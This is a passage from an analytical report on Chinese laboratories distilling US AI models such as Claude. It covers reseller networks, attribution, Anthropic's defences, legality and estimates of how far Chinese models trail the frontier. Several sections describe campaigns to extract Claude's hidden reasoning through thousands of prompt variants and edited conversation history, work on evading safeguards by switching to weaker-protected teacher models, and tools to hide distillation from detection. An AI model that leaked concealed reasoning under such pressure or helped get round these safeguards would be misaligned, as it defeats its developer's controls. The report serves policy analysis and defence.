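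In November, Reuters examined the Chinese side of distillation by reviewing more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. For a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

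These papers are the most independent evidence on record, because the people who did the distilling wrote them. They show that Chinese researchers openly trained models on American outputs, and Reuters found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. But the papers' datasets have thousands of examples, compared with the millions of exchanges in Anthropic's reports, and they don't address whether anyone used fake accounts.

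### How the laboratories reached the models

The main channel is a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations". A reseller opens thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses keys stolen from legitimate customers. It then sells access to people the developer won't serve. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

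The resellers spread requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud providers and aggregators, which are services that sell many companies' models through one interface. The resellers' software switches automatically when one path closes. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams. A subscription usually costs a flat fee, so heavy use can bring the price per token far below what developers charge API customers. Requests paid for with stolen cards or made with stolen keys are billed to somebody else.

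MiniMax went further and set up a reselling business through a shell company, according to Anthropic. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect customers' exchanges for training. That seems likely, although a company might hide its ownership of a reseller simply because reselling breaks the developers' rules.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot quietly passed on almost 300,000 requests over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. DeepSeek did the same to selected customers who were using other companies' coding tools. Real customers bring varied, realistic tasks that a laboratory would otherwise have to invent. Forwarding requests may also have improved the service or freed up the companies' own chips, so training data may not have been the only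 motive.

Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but saved their conversations and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro with a free trial to attract developers whose sessions it could replay. Its evidence is that most of the replaying began as the trial was ending.

Rerouting sent customers' data to a company they hadn't chosen. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working credentials to Anthropic while using Kimi to build an internal system. Anthropic also describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance records on one person, and an operator handling data from a Russian defence agency.

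A laboratory can avoid contact with the US developer by buying saved conversations. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts from vendors that had logged customers' exchanges with Claude. The US developer then sees only the customers' ordinary requests.

### How Anthropic identified the companies

A reseller's accounts carry false names, so Anthropic had to work out who was behind the requests. For the February report it used IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure the accounts shared and, in some cases, observations from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

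Anthropic expresses high confidence in these attributions. They are plausible, because a laboratory that sends millions of requests will probably leave traces of its staff and software, and Anthropic has evidence that nobody outside it can see. Outsiders can't check the attributions, however, because both reports describe the kinds of evidence Anthropic used but don't include the underlying records.

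How much traffic came from each company is less certain than which companies took part. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several laboratories buy from the same resellers. If Anthropic assigned some of this shared traffic to the wrong company, the counts for individual companies would be wrong.

The September advisory adds government backing, but the agencies may not have investigated every case themselves. NSTM-4 had promised that officials and AI companies would share information, so the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' findings. Just Security, which favours sanctions, acknowledged in its spring article that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record didn't show how important distillation was to any particular laboratory.

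### Attempts to recover hidden reasoning

Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace. The API also returns an encrypted reference to the reasoning, so that the model can pick up its earlier work in a long conversation.

The laboratories tried to get Claude to restate the hidden text. One tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different approach. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory based a larger campaign on the ones that worked. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu had built software to extract traces in bulk, and that Alibaba's whole campaign aimed to extract them.

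This confirms that hiding traces didn't keep them from determined rivals, at least until mid-2026. A barrier that fails once in a thousand attempts is weak if a rival can make many thousands of attempts and repeat whatever works. Anthropic's later defences therefore aim to make each attempt slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.

### The defences

Detection starts with groups of accounts, because a single request for help with data analysis looks harmless. The warning signs include thousands of similar prompts aimed at one skill, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and round-the-clock use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost at once and sudden changes in identifying metadata.

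A campaign is harder for a developer to spot when each account sends fewer requests. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account, which is enough to stand out. Moonshot's network relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. If Moonshot spread them evenly over the ten days, each account sent fewer than six a day, as an ordinary user might.

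Anthropic tries to link accounts to the organisation behind them before it acts, so it can ban the whole group at once. Even so, when it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity when it suspects they are reselling access or working from an unsupported country.

Companies could find campaigns sooner if they shared information, because a reseller that spreads requests over several developers may look unremarkable to each. According to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law has limited how much the leading laboratories share, even though they have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information, and Just Security calls for the same assurance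 for information about distillation.

The second defence is to restrict reasoning traces. Attackers commonly edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the messages, tools or instructions that came before the reasoning. This covers accounts created since 31 August, according to *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the French technology site KultureGeek's report on Anthropic's October post. Anthropic also stops older models, which have weaker protections, from reading the traces of newer ones. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it limits each trace to the organisation that made the original request.

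Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise extraction attempts, then screen the requests. Anthropic uses two in sequence and has had internal and external testers look for ways around them. When the company is confident that requests belong to a campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start.

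Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. A laboratory that tries thousands of variations to find one that works now pays for some of the failures too. The charge does less to deter anyone using stolen cards.

A developer can also keep serving a suspected distiller but give it answers that are less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering responses for suspected campaigns. Help Net Security lists several methods, including varying the answers, limiting the depth of reasoning, making the style inconsistent, and secretly routing the distiller to a weaker model. The distiller may take longer to notice this than a ban, and so keeps paying for poor data.

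The experiments in the previous section suggest that cutting the reasoning short or planting a few errors would achieve little, because small students learned well from half-length traces and from training sets with many wrong answers. Other researchers have studied rewriting traces so that they stay useful to readers but teach a student less. According to the agencies, Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such measures.

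### Anthropic's October figures

On 12 October Anthropic announced that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported the claim, along with Anthropic's estimate that its safeguards against distillation have a false positive rate below 0.1 percent. Anthropic describes the safeguards as roughly as robust as the system that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

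Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques and that they sometimes block legitimate requests, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. No independent auditor has confirmed the figures. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the figure would also fall if a campaign learned to look like ordinary traffic. Extraction probably did fall, since Anthropic changed several things that the campaigns relied on, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

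Even a 99 percent cut could leave a rival with a useful amount of data. One percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic measured the cut in reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and many exchanges would make poor examples. But Anthropic reported in September that distillation in its own research had produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

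The 90 to 99 percent figure also covers only the reasoning. A rival that gets fewer traces may still collect final answers and reconstruct the reasoning, or use Claude as a grader. Anthropic's other measures, such as bans and identity checks, limit those uses too.

A rival can also switch to a different teacher model. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, but gave up after Anthropic's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* notes that a US government assessment rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fable's strong defences therefore did little to stop Zhipu, although they may have left it with a worse teacher.

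### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune. At the token prices assumed in the previous section, each trillion tokens would have brought in between $4 million and $20 million. The company had a commercial reason to keep these customers, so it is less likely to ban accounts carelessly or exaggerate their number for effect. But some of the payments came from stolen cards, and the cardholders would probably have disputed them.

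Classifiers that wrongly block only 0.1 percent of legitimate requests can still affect many people. Suppose Anthropic screens a million requests, 10,000 of which are extraction attempts, and its classifiers catch 90 percent of those. They would block 9,000 extraction attempts and 990 legitimate requests, so about one blocked request in ten would be legitimate. If only 1,000 of the million were extraction attempts, the classifiers would block 900 of them and 999 legitimate requests, so more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Some customers whose legitimate requests are blocked are now charged for answers they didn't receive.

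Developers who build products on Claude also lose some control. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that editing earlier parts of a conversation has legitimate uses. It describes alternatives for some of them, but several developers have had to rewrite their software. The restriction on such edits first applied to new accounts on certain models, and with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every API account. Hidden traces also make it harder for honest customers to see why the model went wrong.

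Secretly degraded answers would be worse for a wrongly suspected customer than a refusal. A blocked customer can complain or go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets a weaker model may act on a worse answer. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products. Covert degradation puts part of the burden of that trade-off on customers who don't know they are affected.

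### Motives and counter-charges

The accused companies have mostly not responded to the claims themselves. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters about the October claims, and Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond about their papers. A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July. According to the US official, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. China's Cyberspace Administration did not comment.

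Chinese policy documents encourage companies to distill models so that factories can run smaller and cheaper ones, but they contain no instruction to use American models. According to Reuters, some Chinese developers have recently asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. They seem to think the government might restrict the practice.

The two sides also disagree about how much the campaigns matter, and neither gave Reuters a measurement. A US official told the news agency that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work replied that it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

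Anthropic has an interest in the answer beyond protecting its product. It has long supported US controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and strong Chinese models are often taken as a sign that the controls have failed. In its February report, Anthropic argued that the controls remain worthwhile because these models owe much of their progress to the outputs of American models, and extraction at scale itself requires advanced chips.

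The first part of that argument depends on how much the campaigns contributed, which the exchange counts can't establish. The second part needs qualifying because the teacher runs on the US side, so a rival needs few chips to collect answers. It does need them to train a large student on billions of tokens and to run the reinforcement learning that often follows. Export controls can therefore make distilled data harder to use without making it much harder to collect.

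Critics also accuse US laboratories of complaining about what they do themselves. The laboratories trained their own models on text scraped from the internet, sometimes against the wishes of the sites, and copyright owners are suing them over it. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, responded to Anthropic's February report by calling the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". According to *Milijuni fizičkih knjiga uništeni za treniranje Claudea*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, a US judge found in 2025 that it was fair use for Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans, but the company's earlier use of pirated copies weakened its position.

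Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns relied on tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, that authors can sue US laboratories in US courts, and that Washington has a security interest whatever the companies did. The first two points are real differences in conduct and legal remedy. The third explains why the US government would act, but it doesn't rebut the charge of hypocrisy. The book ruling suggests a more useful comparison, because it depended on how Anthropic obtained the material. By that test, a researcher who openly pays OpenAI for 5,000 answers is in a different position from a company that uses stolen keys.

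### Whether distillation is unlawful

No general law forbids distillation, but an outsider who trains a competitor on a US model's answers may breach a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid this without permission, and OpenAI's restrict it with some exceptions. A breach gives the developer grounds to close an account or sue, but it is hard to sue a reseller with a false name or to collect damages from a company in China. A laboratory that bought saved transcripts, as SenseTime did, may never have agreed to the terms.

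Using false or stolen credentials to get around access restrictions could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which Just Security considers perhaps the most direct fit. Trade-secret law is less certain to apply, because no court has settled whether a model's outputs count as secrets. Answers are hard to call secret when developers sell them to anyone who pays, but developers have a better argument for hidden reasoning, which they take steps to conceal. Under either law, US prosecutors would struggle to bring defendants in China to trial.

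The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, written to counter distillation campaigns, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026. It would have the Commerce Department identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from US models, publish their names, and consider them for the Entity List, which requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending US technology to a listed company. It would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their assets. IAPS points out that the committee's text doesn't classify extraction as trade-secret theft, which would make a separate set of sanctions available. Industry groups worry about the cost to cloud providers of checking their customers, and asset freezes could also affect US firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

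The executive branch can already add companies to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that they act against US security interests. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" where distillation became theft. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but Anthropic still counted over 3.4 million exchanges by the company in the summer of 2026. The list restricts what suppliers may send to a company but does little to stop that company from buying access through a reseller.

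Sanctions on named companies also don't reach other laboratories that learn from those companies' models. When Moonshot or Zhipu publishes the weights of a model trained partly on Claude's answers, any other developer can download and distill it without a reseller or an account at a US company.

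## How much distillation narrows the gap to the frontier

It is hard to measure how much the distillation campaigns improved Chinese models because nobody can observe how far behind their developers would be without American outputs. No laboratory is known to have trained a frontier-scale model both with and without American outputs and compared the results.

Researchers estimate that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that this gap could almost double without distillation, according to the *Economist* article in the Hindustan Times. The article does not explain how he reached this estimate. If Khan is right, a Chinese laboratory that trails by four months with distillation could trail by nearly eight without it, so distillation would determine whether many Chinese laboratories count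 as frontier actors under the six-month cut-off.

### How far behind Chinese models are

A lag usually measures the time since the frontier was at the rival's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the rival will need to reach today's best model, which requires a forecast. Even the backward-looking lag changes in jumps, because laboratories release models weeks or months apart.

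The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits both to the results using this formula:

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

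Other estimates cover different models or skills. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched Zhipu's June model to older American ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared results on published and secret test questions, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Epoch's Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

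| Who measured | Models and skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | about 4 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Tveit Ihle | Chinese models, private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
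| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Chinese models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on secret ones. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report and eight months behind on CAISI's. Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. But on PortBench, a secret CAISI test of moving programs from one language to another, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 percent. The two models tied at about 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, whose science questions are public.

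Distillation could explain this pattern. The blogger thezvi argues in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that distilled models do well on benchmarks and common tasks but generalise poorly, so their scores understate the gap. But a laboratory that trains hard on its own benchmark-like tasks would show the same pattern. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese laboratories may be unintentionally teaching to the test, and *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, says many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on.

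Differences in release delays also make the lag look shorter. Interconnects guesses that Zhipu releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American model is released two months after it is finished and a Chinese one after a week, a four-month lag between release dates means a lag of nearly six months between finishing dates.

### Why the lag alone can't settle the matter

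Two rivals with the same lag can depend on distillation to very different degrees. A simple model makes this clear. Let G be a rival's lag in months and s the months of frontier progress it makes each month through its own work. Let d be the delay that copying can't remove, and c the share of the remaining lag that distillation closes each month. As long as G is larger than d:

monthly change in G = (1 − s) − c × (G − d)

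The lag settles where the change is zero, at G = d + (1 − s) / c.

Three months is a reasonable guess for the delay d. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovations would need perhaps three months for a new training run. A distiller must also collect the stronger model's answers before training.

A self-reliant rival with s = 0.8 and c = 0.2 and a dependent one with s = 0.5 and c = 0.5 both settle at a lag of four months. If distillation stops, the self-reliant rival's lag grows by 0.2 months each month and doubles in 20 months, while the dependent rival's doubles in eight. Khan's "almost double" therefore needs a time frame, and a Chinese laboratory's lag alone isn't enough to tell which kind of rival it is.

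The history of the gap is not much more help in estimating the effect of distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the web companion to an October 2026 report by the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), tracks the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index. The American lead was about 26 points in September 2023 and 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9. These figures are approximate because SCSP read them off a chart by eye. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158.

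SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation, but it concedes that Chinese engineering has made real gains and that a narrowing gap doesn't prove distillation is the cause. The timing supports that caution, since the gap shrank most before January 2025 and most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted date from 2026. Still, American officials trace DeepSeek's collection back to late 2024, and Chinese labs may have needed larger campaigns just to keep up with faster American progress.

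Researchers have also looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. The *Economist* article reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. According to thezvi, GLM-5.2 often says it is Claude and writes recognisably like Claude.

A model's resemblance to American models is decent evidence that their outputs got into its training data, though some could have come from chatbot text on the open web. It is poor evidence of how much ability the model gained from them, because the 2023 imitations of ChatGPT picked up more of its style than its skills. A lack of resemblance wouldn't prove much either, since Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes work at the University of Science and Technology of China on tools to keep distillation from being detected.

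### The case of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same base model, so the whole improvement came from post-training, where distilled data is most useful. Anthropic has documented Zhipu's distillation in the weeks before the release.

GLM-5.3 scored much higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, while Zhipu reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. The two scores come from different testers and possibly different settings. However, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code to be more than twice its predecessor's.

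This brought Zhipu closer to the frontier on some tests than on others. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was well ahead on ExploitBench, at 78.0. It also completed 247 attack-development tasks in six hours, against 130 for GLM-5.3. On testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, GLM-5.3 rose seven points to 60, three behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

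In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks by itself. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so by that standard Zhipu was about four months behind. Barry's estimate of six to seven months is probably a better guide to the overall cyber lag, because building a complete attack at all is easier than doing so as often as Mythos Preview does.

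It is harder to say how much of the gain came from American outputs. After failing with Fable, Zhipu had turned to Opus 4.6 and another American model, but CAISI had already found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. If so, GLM-5.2 had little to gain from Opus 4.6's outputs, and most of the improvement came from the other teacher model or from Zhipu's own training. Barry's estimate complicates this, because six to seven months before August is about when Opus 4.6 came out, so GLM-5.3 itself was only around that level on Epoch's index.

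Zhipu's explanation is that it used "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute" for reinforcement learning. Interconnects finds this convincing and argues that nobody can simply distil such environments or the infrastructure to run them. That is true of the infrastructure, but a strong model can write tasks and grade attempts, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have had Claude do both. American models could therefore have contributed a lot to GLM-5.3 even if it was trained to imitate little of their text.

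### ByteDance stops, and the defences tighten

Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result, according to the *Economist* article, which relies on a paraphrase in the Chinese tech blog LatePost. ByteDance has other income, so it can afford to offer weaker models for a while.

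ByteDance's decision to give up distillation while its rivals continued is about the closest thing to an experiment on this subject. Zhang's admission is meaningful because it was awkward to make. But he gave no measurement, and the decision is also a flattering explanation for a lag that may have other causes, such as the company's choice of research projects. ByteDance could also have lost more than a company that had planned for years without distillation, because it gave up an established source of data before building a replacement.

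The tighter defences of October offer a way to test the effect of distillation across several companies. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that Chinese models could trail by up to nine months. It started from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

The nine-month figure is better read as a forecast than as a measurement. A backward lag can grow by at most one month per month, which happens only if the rival makes no progress. To reach nine months by the end of November, a rival would have needed to start with the longest lag in Mozilla's range and make no progress for three months, but Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in that time.

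The Artificial Analysis index scores quoted in these reports are also misleading. In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were three points behind Claude Opus 5. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. The gap widened partly because of these changes and partly because of strong new American models.

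Even a well-measured lag would not isolate the effect of distillation, because limits on chips and on distillation would slow the same companies at the same time. The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed releases because it had fewer chips. The Information reported that DeepSeek was struggling with the new obstacles to distillation. Laboratories that released models in November had probably collected much of their training data before the defences changed, so the effect of October's measures should appear later.

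A better comparison would be between laboratories that lost access to rented chips and those that didn't. DeepSeek is a candidate for this comparison because it is moving to Huawei's chips, but the move could slow the company down.

### The sceptics and the replies

Sceptics first point out that the number of exchanges a laboratory collects doesn't track the quality of its models. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, yet CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May. In the summer Alibaba collected about eight times as many exchanges a day as Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 then tied with Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model. But Anthropic's counts leave out exchanges with other American models and bought transcripts, so they are a rough guide to how much data each laboratory had.

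The February volumes were still large enough to matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The main fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion tokens. The newsletter calls DeepSeek's share negligible. It adds that training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, so using them well takes research.

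This argument shows that the amount of data is a poor measure of distillation's contribution, but it doesn't show that the contribution is small. In the experiments described earlier, laboratories got large gains from a thousand well-chosen examples. A company that needs fewer exchanges than its competitors may be better at distillation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes a stronger case, based on how reinforcement learning works. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils from other companies' models. He argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, for which another model's text is of little use. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 without any such starting data. If a task is too hard at first, a laboratory can sample many answers and train on the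 successful ones.

Beren also points out that American laboratories pay human experts, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to write out solutions. Chinese laboratories could hire experts at home, but copying from models is much cheaper. Interconnects adds that American data companies have begun selling to Chinese laboratories, and may be selling them the same training environments that American laboratories use. If these substitutes are good, a laboratory that lost access to Claude would replace part of the distilled data, and its lag would grow by less than the value of that data suggests.

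Substitutes for distillation require money and chips. Beren concedes that sampling until something works is "a bit inefficient in compute", but it is very inefficient for a student model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries. Chinese laboratories are also shorter of chips than American ones. Interconnects, although sceptical of the larger claims, describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone who can't buy enough chips. Distillation is therefore more valuable to a laboratory the fewer chips it has.

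Sceptics also credit Chinese talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the NeurIPS conference, are of Chinese origin, the *Economist* article reports. The figure includes many who work in the United States, so it overstates the talent available to Chinese laboratories.

Chinese laboratories also differ too much for a single figure to represent them well. Interconnects considers Moonshot strongest at pretraining, the initial training on large text collections, and Zhipu strongest at post-training. Distilled data probably helped some of the laboratories' models more than others, and ByteDance has stopped using it.

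American agencies reject the sceptics' view and call distillation the "critical core" of the named companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but a company can build its strategy around distillation and still lose only a few months without it. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict models because of it.

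Distillation most likely saves a Chinese lab months rather than years, and it saves more time for labs with few chips and weak data of their own. Khan's estimate is consistent with this, but an estimate half as large would be too.

### Whether a distiller can overtake

The *Economist* article compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. Zhang reportedly takes a slightly milder view, that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it difficult to truly surpass the leader.

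In the simple model above, copying can reduce a rival's lag only to d. The lag shrinks further only if s is greater than 1, which means the rival's own research moves faster than the leader's. The claim that a distiller can never overtake the leader therefore assumes that its own research will always be slower. That may be true of a laboratory with far fewer chips, but it doesn't follow from the laboratory's use of distillation.

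A distilled model can surpass its teacher more easily than it can surpass the best model available. Interconnects recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from Opus. In dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026), security testers describe a private evaluation in which models had to find and exploit flaws the testers had already discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 beat Opus 4.6, the model from which Zhipu had allegedly distilled it. The questions were private, so memorised benchmark answers can't explain the result. But Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview by then, so GLM 5.1 had surpassed its alleged teacher but not the best model.

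Distillation may also change the pace of a laboratory's research. Some Chinese researchers worry that if AI systems begin to build their own successors, the work will depend on infrastructure that distillers never had to develop. But a laboratory can use the compute that distillation saves for experiments. Whether it does so depends partly on its finances. ByteDance can wait for its research to produce results. Zhipu listed its shares in January 2026, and its stock price reacts to benchmark scores.

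The *Economist* article's suggestion that America could slow down without being overtaken, because its followers would slow too, holds only for a follower that does almost nothing but copy. For example, a rival's own research might yield 0.6 months of frontier progress each month. If the leader halves its pace and the rival doesn't slow down, that research is worth 1.2 months at the leader's new speed, and the rival starts to gain even without distilling the leader's models.

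## Hiring researchers away from rival labs

A rival overtakes the leader only if its research moves faster than the leader's. Training on the leader's outputs does little to speed up the rival's research, but hiring the leader's researchers can. Hiring them doesn't involve transferring any weights, and it is usually legal.

### What a researcher brings along

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the methods behind a strong model sit on developers' hard drives, in documents and chat channels, and in the minds of researchers, executives and many other staff. The experts they consulted rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. A competitor with money can get at these methods more easily than any of those attackers, by offering a job to someone who knows them.

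A recruit can convey some of what she knows in a sentence, such as which change to the architecture helped. Knowing what failed can be worth more, because laboratories rarely publish their failures. Suppose a team has 40 ideas for improving its training, and testing each one takes 500 chips for a week. At $2 per chip-hour, each test costs $168,000 and all 40 cost $6.7 million. If the team has chips for only one test at a time, the work takes 40 weeks. A recruit who remembers that 30 of the ideas failed at her last job saves the team $5 million and 30 weeks, and the time matters more than the money to a company that spends billions. She could also mislead the team, because an idea that failed on last year's model may work on a larger one.

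The skill of running a large training job is harder to put into words. *OPT* (2022), by Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta, describes training a 175-billion-parameter model over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Someone who has been through such a run has a better sense of when to wait, when to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, and when to abandon the run.

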